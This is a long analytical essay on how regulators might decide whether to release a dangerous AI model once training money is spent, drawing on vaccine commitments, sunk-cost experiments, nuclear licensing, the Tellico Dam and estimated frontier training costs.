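*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews the first trial of such a commitment. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that committed to supply 30 million doses a year, out of the 200 million needed, secured 15% of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each did so in 2010.

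By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children, but nobody knows how many would have received them anyway. The economists compare the programme with rotavirus vaccine, which the same agency supported over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison by people who had helped to design the programme. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation, lists robustness checks as an obvious next step. Because the vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, the programme tested whether an advance commitment increases manufacturing capacity, not whether it leads to new vaccines.

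An AI regulator could make its promise without a fund, but it would need something like the escrow account, such as a law that stops it from adding conditions later. The harder problem is that a model might meet every stated condition and still be dangerous. Kremer and colleagues face a milder version, since a vaccine could meet its specification and still be of little use. They make each country pay part of the price, so that countries can decline a bad vaccine, and call this a "kill switch". It works because the people who would get the bad vaccine can also turn it down, whereas someone harmed by an AI model may never have been a customer and so may have had no chance to refuse it.

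The FDA, the American drug regulator, uses a compromise described in its *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018). Before a clinical trial starts, a company can ask the agency to agree that the trial's design is good enough to support an application. The agency can then withdraw its agreement only if a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, emerges after the trial has begun. It does not promise to approve the drug. CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments* reports that the agency had rescinded fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements since 1997. Even so, FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* warns that each reversal makes the process less valuable, particularly when the trial is nearly complete.

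*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for AI models that borrows from aircraft certification and would give developers less certainty. The regulator would authorise training first and write the release requirements during the run, adding special conditions if the model developed unexpected abilities. This is sensible for safety, because the regulator learns from the run. But although the developer would consult the regulator beforehand, it would start spending before it knew exactly what requirements it had to meet.

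How generous the promise should be depends on whether promising too little or too much is the worse mistake. Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that companies would refuse to take part, because losing a vaccine is far worse than overpaying for one. With a dangerous AI model, the worse mistake may be to approve it, and the same reasoning would then favour a stricter promise that leaves more room to reconsider.

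### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can also act after release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; published in *Management Science* in 2022) compares approval before release, forced withdrawal afterwards, and liability for harm.

In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests, which gradually shift everyone's beliefs. It then drops the product or releases it, and evidence keeps arriving while people use it. The firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would skip the tests, release the product at once and never withdraw it.

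If only the firm benefits from a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one leads to the best outcome, as it did for the developer that bore all the harm in the previous section's example. Usually other people also benefit and the firm cannot charge them, so full liability makes it give up too soon. When these outside benefits are small, the regulator should approve and withdraw products at the ideal standards and impose some liability, which discourages the firm from testing poor prospects for too long. When they are large, the regulator should drop liability and set both standards more leniently than the ideal, because the firm pays for the tests and a strict standard would lower its chance of earning the money back.

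Such a regulator commits to being lenient to encourage early spending, whereas the gatekeeper in the running example has to commit to being strict. This is because early spending in the model of Henry and colleagues buys information about a product whose quality is already fixed, while in the running example it makes the AI model less likely to be dangerous. A developer that expects leniency has less reason to spend money on reducing that danger. AI developers do both kinds of work before a release, so a gatekeeper who relaxed the standard to encourage testing could weaken the incentive to build a safer model.

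Henry and colleagues use their results to explain why approval and liability differ between industries. Aircraft makers face fairly lenient certification and a serious threat of liability. Drug companies rarely face liability, which fits the theory because drugs have larger benefits for people other than their makers. Under their theory, drug approval should also be lenient, but clinical trials are strict. They attribute this to the agency's difficulty in monitoring drugs after approval and so withdrawing them in time.

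Withdrawal is also the weakest tool when the product is an AI model. In the main version of the model, harm builds up while the product is on sale and stops when the firm withdraws it. A developer can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. A single attack could do its damage before any warning arrived.

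If withdrawal is possible, the regulator has another chance to hold up the firm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator should commit not to reopen a decision, given that it learns more once an activity is under way but undoing the activity is costly. The case for a later review is stronger if the firm can signal what it privately knows. For example, a developer that volunteers for a later review may be signalling that it expects good news.

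### What keeps hold-up in check

Hold-up is worst when the two sides deal with each other only once. Klein and colleagues regard the threat of losing future business as a major restraint on cheating between companies, because contracts cannot cover everything and lawsuits are expensive. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the same restraint in drug regulation. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers also depend on a stream of new models, so a regulator with the power to block releases could make them regret training a model first and then pressing for its approval.

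The gatekeeper also has a reason to hold back. If it demands 500 from every model that passes, the developer breaks even and may keep training. If it demands 1,500 once, it gains an extra 1,000, but developers may then stop training, and it loses the 500 it would have collected from each later model. It ends up with less overall if more than two later models would have passed.

These restraints work only if each side can see what the other is doing. Drug regulators know which molecule they are dealing with and follow its trials as they happen. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI fits this pattern, partly because the product to be approved is hard to define. If a developer keeps updating a model after approval, the regulator could be unsure whether the developer has broken its commitments.

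Sales in other countries protect the developer, just as the second publisher's offer of $3,500 protected the press owner. If one country accounts for 500 of the 1,500, its regulator cannot extract more than 500, because the developer would leave that market rather than give up more. But if every country's regulator extracted as much as it could, together they could still take the full 1,500.

A country that refuses a dangerous model gives up the model's benefits, but if the model is sold abroad, someone there can still use it to attack that country's banks or hospitals. A refusal rule is therefore much stronger when the gatekeeper can stop the release everywhere. Usually only the developer or its home government can do that.

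## What people and institutions do after the money is spent

A gatekeeper who correctly ignores sunk costs may still release a dangerous model, because the revenue from releasing it is still to come. Real decision-makers may also count the money already spent, which would push them further towards release. Psychologists have looked for this tendency since the 1970s, but the evidence is weaker than the fame of the "sunk cost fallacy" suggests. The record of regulators' and legislatures' decisions on half-built dams and finished reactors is in some ways more informative.

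### Experiments on sunk costs

In a classic 1976 experiment by the management scholar Barry Staw, business students played a finance executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They all then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million as they liked. Students who had picked a division and watched it do badly gave it an average of about $13 million, while the other groups averaged less than $10 million for the previously chosen division. Staw called this escalation of commitment. Since everyone's company had spent the same $10 million, the difference came from feeling responsible for the first decision.

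The result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's scenario to 365 people in Polish, about 50% more than he had tested. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it first. Staw had asked his responsible group to justify their choice in writing, but the replication did not, which might matter. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

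In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer tested whether people who had paid more for theatre tickets used more of them. They had a university theatre randomly charge season-ticket buyers the full price of $15, or a discounted $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The sample was only 54 people, and the discounts may have lowered attendance by making the plays seem worse.

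Arkes and Blumer's experiment with an unfinished aircraft more closely resembles the decision to release an AI model. Students imagined running a company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish. Other students considered the same plane before any work had begun, and only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million on it. In case students thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, Arkes and Blumer raised the cost of starting from scratch to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 would have spent the money.

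The comparison isn't quite fair, so the result doesn't show a pure fallacy. The first group could get a $10 million plane for the last part of its cost, while the others could pay $1 million for a $1 million plane or $10 million for a $10 million plane. No group could buy a nearly finished plane cheaply without having paid for the earlier work. Someone who ignored sunk costs might therefore refuse to start the plane but choose to finish it once it was nearly built, just as a gatekeeper might oppose training a model but favour releasing it once it exists. Arkes and Blumer describe their more complex scenarios as "less pure" than the theatre tickets.

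Two of Arkes and Blumer's other results matter for gatekeepers. Students told they had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, against 34% among those who had not, so past spending may distort the forecast as well as the decision. When the story was about somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students would have finished the plane, a smaller share than when the story put them in charge. Distance from the project seems to help a little, though they found no such difference in another scenario and drew no firm conclusion.

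Studying economics did not make students less prone to the sunk cost effect. Students had paid for two ski trips that fell on the same weekend, a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more and a $100 trip, and had to choose one. About a third picked the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics. One group was in an economics class at the time and had covered sunk costs that term.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. On average, a higher sunk cost shifted people's choices towards the option they had paid for by about half a standard deviation (0.496), usually considered a medium-sized effect. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the figure was 0.443. In those decisions the effect was smaller among non-students and larger when a long time passed between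 the first investment and the later one. Familiarity with economics again made no reliable difference. Roth and colleagues warn that their figures are net effects, especially for projects, and may include influences other than sunk costs, as the aircraft scenario shows.

Experiments with real money tend to find smaller sunk cost effects. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) had people dig for treasure in a computer game. Players paid a high or low price to sail to each island and then chose when to leave. If sunk costs mattered, players would stay longer on islands that had been expensive to reach. The effect was surprisingly small across eleven variations of the game. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) asked people to invest in a project and then decide whether to invest in it again. They did not find the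 standard sunk cost bias.

The largest recent test, *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025), had a similar result. In it, 1,806 people paid $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a tedious counting task. They knew the possible prices beforehand, so a high price could not suggest a better task. Paying $2 more kept people at the task for about one extra minute in fourteen, or 0.09 standard deviations. The paper also varied how long YouTube users had to watch an advert before they could skip it. A longer wait did not make people watch more of the video overall, and some left before the video started.

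Safety thresholds are meant to protect people, but none of these experiments involves danger to others. *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) comes closest. In one of its twelve stories, you take your niece and nephew to a film, using either tickets you bought for $50 or free vouchers. Five minutes in, either the film turns out to be boring or one of the children is terrified. In the first experiment, people were more likely to stay through a dull film if they had paid, but paying made no significant difference when staying would hurt someone. A second experiment did not reproduce this contrast, but a third, with a stronger statistical design, supported it.

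This is mildly reassuring. But the frightened child is in the next seat, while the people an AI model might harm are strangers, and the harm is an estimated probability. A gatekeeper may respond less strongly to a number in a report than to a crying child.

The sunk-cost bias looks real but modest, and it probably shrinks further when people have their own money at stake. It is therefore a poor explanation for releases of dangerous models.

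### When past spending is a good reason to continue

Some behavior that looks like the sunk cost fallacy may be rational. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue that people in many situations have good reasons to react to sunk costs, involving information, reputation, or limited money and time.

Past spending could plausibly affect an AI developer's decisions in three ways. It can be evidence of a model's value, because a company that has paid for every stage of a model has usually seen encouraging results along the way. A billion-dollar model is therefore likely to be worth more than one that its makers dropped early. A chief executive who needs investors for the next model may also fear getting a reputation for abandoning projects. And a company that has used up most of its cash may be unable to train a replacement, so the model it has is the only product it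 can sell.

These reasons concern the model's value to the developer, not its safety. A gatekeeper could fairly consider the information about the model's value, and perhaps the risk that the developer will fail. But an executive's wish to look decisive to investors is hardly a reason for anyone else to accept more danger.

Outsiders can also exploit the tendency to finish what others have begun. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear executive who said, around 1980, that the industry could defeat its opponents by starting to build as many plants as possible before anyone challenged the licences. By then there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody sensible would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer treat this reasoning as irrational, but it was a reasonable prediction of what regulators would do, and American law had made the strategy possible twenty years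 earlier.

### Fermi 1 and the momentum argument

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, asked to build a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Engineers had little experience with breeders, and a small experimental one in Idaho had partly melted the year before. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its safety advisory committee reported that it did not have enough information to be confident that the plant could run at that site without endangering the public.

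The AEC issued a provisional construction permit anyway. It reasoned that research during construction would answer the open questions, and that it could make its full safety finding when the company applied for an operating licence. Trade unions with members in the area sued, arguing that the law required the full finding before construction.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan's majority opinion read the Atomic Energy Act as creating a two-step system, in which the agency could decide the first step on less complete information. The company's spending did not trouble him, because the company had known from the start that it was building at its own risk and might lose all the money.

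Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this was naive about agencies. Once millions had been invested, he wrote, the momentum would be on the side of the applicant and not the public. He attributed this partly to the wish to rescue the investment and partly to the agency's stake in its own decision. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'," he wrote. The economics in the earlier sections leaves out this second motive, because the gatekeeper there only weighs gains and harms. An agency that allowed construction would later be judging its own decision, much like the students in Staw's experiment who had picked the failing division.

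The majority had a serious argument too. Engineers can learn some facts about a new kind of reactor only by building it, so an agency that required complete proof beforehand might never permit one. The same is true of an AI model with a 0.3 chance of tripping a threshold, if no test before training can show whether it will. Deciding first on building and later on use is valuable, provided that the later decision could still be a refusal.

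The AEC licensed the reactor, Fermi 1, for low-power operation in 1963 and for full power at the end of 1965. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium, from metal plates the designers had added late as an extra safety measure, blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt and the plant released no dangerous amount of radiation, but repairs kept it shut until 1970. The company then struggled to pay for new fuel. In 1972 the AEC declined to extend the licence, and the plant closed for good, having cost more than $100 million and produced very little electricity.

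This does not prove that Douglas was right about momentum, because the AEC might have licensed Fermi 1 after honestly concluding that the research had settled its doubts. Other plants provide stronger evidence. No American licensing board refused an operating licence to a plant at or near completion until January 1984, when one turned down the Byron station in Illinois because it did not trust the owner's checks on the construction work. An appeal board reopened the matter within months, inspectors looked again, and Byron had its full licence by early 1985.

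One refusal in about a quarter of a century, soon overturned, fits Douglas's prediction well. A more innocent explanation is that regulators visited the sites for years and could order changes before a plant was finished. Probably both played a part. The innocent explanation could also apply to AI companies that test checkpoints and fix problems along the way, and an outsider who sees only a long run of approvals cannot easily tell which is correct.

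### Moving the decision before construction

By the 1980s the nuclear industry, too, was complaining that the decision to let a plant operate came too late. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, imposed new requirements on plants already under construction. Opponents could also raise safety questions at the operating-licence hearing, when the owner was paying interest on billions of dollars and could not yet sell any electricity. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire was ready in 1986, but its main owner went bankrupt before the plant got its full licence in 1990. The delay was largely due to officials in neighbouring Massachusetts, who refused to help plan an evacuation.

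Douglas worried that the late hearing would leave the developer with too much power, while the industry worried that it would leave the developer with too little. Either can happen, as with hold-up in general.

In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a combined licence, which covers construction and operation in one decision before the main building work starts. The company applies with a complete design, often one that the NRC has already certified for use at any suitable site. The licence lists the inspections and tests the plant must undergo and the results it must achieve. The NRC checks that the plant has met these criteria before the owner loads fuel. Opponents can get a hearing at that point only by showing that the plant has failed a criterion, or will fail it, and that this would matter for safety. They can no longer argue that the design was inadequate. A federal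 appeals court upheld the rule in 1992, and Congress wrote the system into law the same year.

This commits both sides in advance. The owner knows what it must achieve before it spends the money. The regulator states its conditions while a refusal would waste little money, and it can still suspend a licence if it learns of a new danger. Douglas had wanted the main safety finding to come before construction, and the nuclear industry eventually asked for something similar.

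The combined licence settled most safety questions before construction, but owners still had to decide later whether finishing a reactor made business sense. The NRC issued the first combined licences in 2012, for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Vogtle's owners finished theirs years late and at more than twice the planned cost. The owners of V.C. Summer had spent about $9 billion when they gave up in 2017. Their sunk costs did not keep them building, because finishing would have cost too much more. An AI developer deciding whether to release a trained model, by contrast, has very little left to pay.

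### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and power stations, began work on the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would cover. A few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required federal agencies to make sure their projects did not wipe out listed species. Local people sued, and the trial judge agreed that the dam would probably destroy the fish but refused to halt construction. He thought a court should not apply a new statute to a project so near completion, and he noted that stopping would waste about $53 million of the $78 million already spent.

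In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the dam by a vote of 6 to 3. Chief Justice Burger admitted that it might seem curious to halt a nearly finished project, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, to save a three-inch fish. But Congress had made no exception for projects already under way, and the Court declined to create one. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought Congress could not have intended such waste.

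The Court could refuse to let TVA finish the dam because the statute did not allow it to weigh the dam against the fish. A public-minded gatekeeper who had weighed the fish against a nearly complete dam might well have let TVA finish, as the trial judge did. The ruling shows that a rule without exceptions can stop a project even when it is almost finished, though the reaction suggests that such a rule may not last long.

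Within months, Congress amended the Act to create a committee of senior officials that could exempt a project if its benefits clearly outweighed the alternatives. Congress sent Tellico to the committee first, and in January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt it. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that the dam was 95% complete and that its total benefits still did not cover the cost of finishing it. That cost included the valuable farmland that the reservoir would flood, which TVA could still save by stopping.

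Schultze rightly left out the $100 million already spent, and finishing the dam still looked like a loss.

Congress went ahead anyway. In June 1979 a Tennessee congressman added an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill, and the House accepted it in under a minute without anyone reading it aloud. The Senate agreed narrowly in September, President Carter signed the bill, and TVA closed the gates in November. (Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the species survived.)

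Supporters of the dam talked about the waste of stopping, but this may not have been the sunk cost fallacy, because politicians can have other motives. Tellico was expected to bring jobs and lakeside land to people in one district, while taxpayers everywhere paid for it. Arkes and Blumer make a similar point about the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal whose defenders in the Senate said in 1981 that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already invested. The senators may have had other reasons, but they evidently expected the sunk cost argument to persuade people. A developer seeking approval for a model that has tripped a threshold could use the same argument.

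### Finished plants that never opened

If money already spent always won, nobody would abandon a finished power station. Several owners have had to.

Austria built its first nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, between 1972 and 1978. As opposition grew, the government held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to start it up. Voters decided against it, 50.5% to 49.5%, and parliament then banned nuclear power. Publicly owned electricity companies had paid for the plant, so the loss fell on Austrian electricity customers and taxpayers. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, hoping the decision would be reversed.

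The Long Island Lighting Company finished the Shoreham nuclear plant, east of New York City, in 1984. It had expected to spend less than $100 million but spent about $6 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every plant to have a workable evacuation plan. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, concluded that nobody could evacuate that part of Long Island in time and refused to take part in any plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The NRC allowed low-power tests and granted a full licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar and close it. In return, the state let the company raise its prices, so customers bore most of the loss. Shareholders went several years without a dividend.

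At Kalkar, near the Dutch border, West Germany finished a fast breeder reactor in 1985 after about twelve years of construction and roughly 7 billion marks. The German, Belgian and Dutch governments, along with some utilities, paid most of the bill. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia, whose government had turned against breeders, refused to issue the final permit and became more opposed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 1990 Germany's constitutional court confirmed that the federal government could give the state instructions on licensing. But keeping the reactor ready cost around 100 million marks a year and demand for breeders had faded, and the federal government cancelled the project in 1991.

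Austrian voters, Suffolk County and North Rhine-Westphalia stopped these plants. Unlike the agency in Douglas's dissent, the first two did not have to admit that a plant they had approved was an unsafe white elephant, and in North Rhine-Westphalia a new government had taken over the case. Two of the three also represented people whom an accident would have endangered. The federal regulator, which had a national view and a long history with the project, approved Shoreham.

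Refusing the plant was also easier because Austria could burn coal instead, and it soon built a coal-fired station a few miles from Zwentendorf. The losses were large, but governments and regulated utilities could spread them over millions of people, few of whom lost enough to fight hard for the plant. The owners had to accept the result because they could not move the reactor to a country that would let it run.

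These three cases show that people can abandon a plant even after spending billions on it, and that a narrow vote or a county's refusal to cooperate can be enough to stop it from opening. They do not show that such outcomes are common. Hundreds of reactors around the world went into service once finished, and these three are famous partly because they are unusual.

### What carries over to AI models

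Justice Douglas's point that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant" applies best to AI. At most AI companies, the leaders who decide on the release also approved the training run, so they are closer to the spending than the AEC was. The nuclear record suggests giving a veto to someone who did not help start the project and who answers to people the model might harm.

It is harder to see who would oppose an AI model's release as Suffolk County opposed Shoreham. A reactor endangers a particular place, whose residents know they are at risk, have a local government and can withhold something the plant needs. An AI model could contribute to an attack anywhere, so it has no equivalent group of neighbours. The public may also learn that a model exists only when it is almost ready for release, whereas Shoreham's opponents had more than ten years to organise.

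A regulated utility can charge its captive customers for a cancelled project, but an AI developer can't, so its investors would bear most of the cost if a release were refused. The company's leaders therefore have a stronger reason to resist than Shoreham's owner did once the state had offered it higher prices. But an outside regulator may find a loss to investors easier to accept than a rise in everyone's electricity bill. Companies do sometimes decide against a release themselves, as OpenAI did when it shelved a model in 2026.

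Only part of combined licensing would work for AI models. The NRC can approve a reactor before construction because engineers can predict from the drawings roughly how it will behave. Nobody can predict a model's abilities that way from a training plan, so a regulator could not promise in advance that the finished model would be acceptable. It could still fix the list of tests and required results before the money is spent, as the NRC does, and refuse to renegotiate it afterwards.

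The biggest difference between reactors and AI models is how long they stay in use. American reactors receive licences for 40 years, and many run for longer, so an owner who waits three years for permission loses a small share of the plant's working life (though the interest can be ruinous, as it was at Seabrook). A leading AI model may have only months before a better one replaces it. If the model in the running example would earn its 1,500 evenly over a year, three more months of testing would cost the developer 375, unless it could sell the model for three months longer at the end. Pressure to release a model can therefore build within weeks of a failed test, whereas pressure around a reactor took years. On the other hand, a developer that gives up one model keeps the chips, the staff and much of what they learned, while the owners of Zwentendorf were left with a building. The abandoned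 model would also soon have been obsolete anyway.

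## How much a refusal to release costs

Refusing to release an AI model costs the developer what it would have earned from the release, minus whatever the model is still worth unreleased. The training bill is not part of this cost, because the developer has paid it whichever way the decision goes. The bill does show how much a developer stakes when it starts a run, but the published figures are easy to misread.

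### What a frontier model costs to train

The quoted cost of a model often covers only its final training run, which produces the version the developer releases. That run is a small part of the total, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. The study estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6%, a little under $500 million, paid for the final runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released.

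MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their computing bills when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs made up about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each run. They divided the number of calculations in the run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rent. For pre-training, they assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ calculations could cost from $60 million to $280 million.

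Spending has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this includes the computing that serves customers. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's computing costs for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of the year. If between a tenth and a fifth of that went on final runs, they cost Anthropic roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in six months. The share may be different by now, since the estimates of it come from earlier years and mostly from smaller companies. Still, $1 billion, the training cost in the running example, is plausible for a leading company's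 largest model.

Accountants could defend several different cost figures for the same model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to the paper, that figure left out the cost of a stronger model whose outputs helped train DeepSeek-V3. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including versions it tried and discarded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving the discarded versions out. Neither rule settles how to divide the cost of basic research shared by several models.

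EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower first-half figure than the $9.7 billion Kahn reports from the same filing, perhaps because the two totals cover different items. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI cites press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was spread over several years, so it probably understates what OpenAI paid for that computing.

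The choice of figure can also depend on the audience. A developer has a reason to quote only the cost of the final training run if it wants to look efficient or stay below a legal limit based on cost, and to include all its costs if it later wants to argue that blocking the model would be a waste.

By the time the safety tests finish, the money already spent on computing and salaries is sunk. Future salaries and computing contracts are harder to classify, because the developer will pay most of them whatever happens to this model but can move the staff and chips to another one.

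Serving customers costs little compared with what they pay. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, which left about 85 cents of each dollar of sales to pay for everything else. At that ratio, the model in the example would need sales of about 1,760 to produce its release value of 1,500.

### What the developer gives up

If the developer scraps the model in the example and can do nothing else with it, it loses 1,500. If it can get 400 from the model in some other way, it loses 1,100. These amounts would be the same if training had cost 3,000 instead of 1,000.

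Releasing the model that tripped the threshold is worth only 300 to a public-minded gatekeeper. If the blocked model's salvage value is more than 300, which is a fifth of its release value, the gatekeeper does better by refusing and would do so without an earlier promise.

A company that ignores harm to others is harder to persuade with salvage value. It would hold the model back voluntarily only if the salvage value were above 1,500, while a company that expected to pay for half of the harm would do so above 900.

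A high salvage value could also make developers careless, because they would lose less if a model tripped a threshold. If the gatekeeper blocks every tripped model, the early safety investment of 100 is worthwhile for the developer as long as the salvage value is below 1,100. If the salvage value is between 300 and 1,100, the gatekeeper wants to refuse release and the developer still wants to make the safety investment, so the time-inconsistency problem disappears, provided that the salvaged model does no harm.

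The release value should include only the extra money that the new model brings in, because many customers would keep paying for the developer's older models if it held the new one back. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how much business a company keeps when its models fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts the quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion and thinks the company's models had slipped relative to those of its rivals. Revenue still grew 45% in three months, which he calls disappointing by Anthropic's standards. This suggests that a company without the best model may grow more slowly for a while but keep most of its customers. Demand for AI was rising quickly at the time, however, so a company in a flatter market might have lost more.

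### What a delay costs

The most obvious way to salvage a blocked model is to fix the problem and release it later. How much value it keeps depends on how quickly it goes out of date. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) at six to twelve months. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI expected abilities that first appear in the leading models to be widely available within a year.

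Suppose the earnings from the model in the example halve every six months as rivals improve, whether or not the model is on sale yet. After a delay of *d* months, the release value is 1,500 × 2^(−*d*/6). A delay of one month therefore costs 164, and three months cost 439. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption about the model's earnings | Cost of a one-month delay | Cost of a three-month delay |
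|---|---|---|
| All sales move later, and the developer loses only interest at 10% a year | 12 | 35 |
| Earnings halve every twelve months | 84 | 239 |
| Earnings are level for a year, then a successor replaces the model on a fixed date | 125 | 375 |
| Earnings halve every six months | 164 | 439 |

The first row is too optimistic for a company with close rivals. The last may be too pessimistic, because a developer can lose its benchmark lead faster than it loses customers. PitchBook points out that businesses that have built Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems cannot easily switch. A developer with customers like these can wait longer than one trying to win customers from a rival.

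Developers seem reluctant to delay releases. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that more training would have taken more time, and that OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of strong market pressure.

Even if earnings halve every six months, a public-minded gatekeeper should be willing to wait many months for a fix. If the fix were free and removed all the harm, waiting would beat immediate release for almost 14 months, because the release value would stay above 300 until then. If the safeguards cost 200 and left expected harm of 100, as in the earlier hold-up example, waiting would be better for nearly eight months. A developer that bore none of the harm would rather release at once, since waiting one month and paying for the safeguards would cut its earnings from 1,500 to 1,136.

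A fix may also fail. If it succeeded after three months of work, cost 200 and left harm of 100, it would be worth 761 in total. The gatekeeper would therefore prefer trying the fix to immediate release only if they thought it had at least a 40% chance of success.

Waiting also weakens the case for releasing the model unfixed. After about two months, the value of releasing it falls below the expected harm of 1,200, and a gatekeeper who held out that long would no longer be tempted to give in. This assumes the expected harm stays the same. If rivals have released equally dangerous models in the meantime, one more does less additional harm, and the temptation could last.

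### Other uses for a blocked model

A developer could sell the model only to customers it has vetted, at a higher price. It could earn the 300 that makes refusal worthwhile by selling a tenth as much as planned at twice the profit per answer. This looks feasible for a company like Anthropic, because businesses that pay by usage provide about 80% of its revenue, and a business's identity and purposes are easier to check than an anonymous individual's. But vetted customers can also misuse a model or let someone steal their access. If a tenth of the harm remained, restricted sales would have to earn more than 420.

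Refusing a public release can also attract attention. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that this unusual stance might benefit the company in the long run.

The developer can also keep the base model, the model as it stands after pre-training, and build a different product on it. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI planned to do this with the base of GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling that model's release. Suppose pre-training accounted for 600 of the 1,000 in the example, and the developer would otherwise have to repeat it for its next model. Reusing the base model then saves 600 in future spending, twice what the gatekeeper needs.

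A larger training bill strengthens the case for refusing release. The more a base model would cost to replace, the more it is worth keeping, and the less the developer loses by holding back one version built on it.

Reusing the pre-trained base model works only if the problem came from the later stages of training. In that case, a developer can repeat reinforcement learning with different tasks or scoring. But if the model learned something dangerous from its pre-training data, a successor built on the same base may well trip the same threshold.

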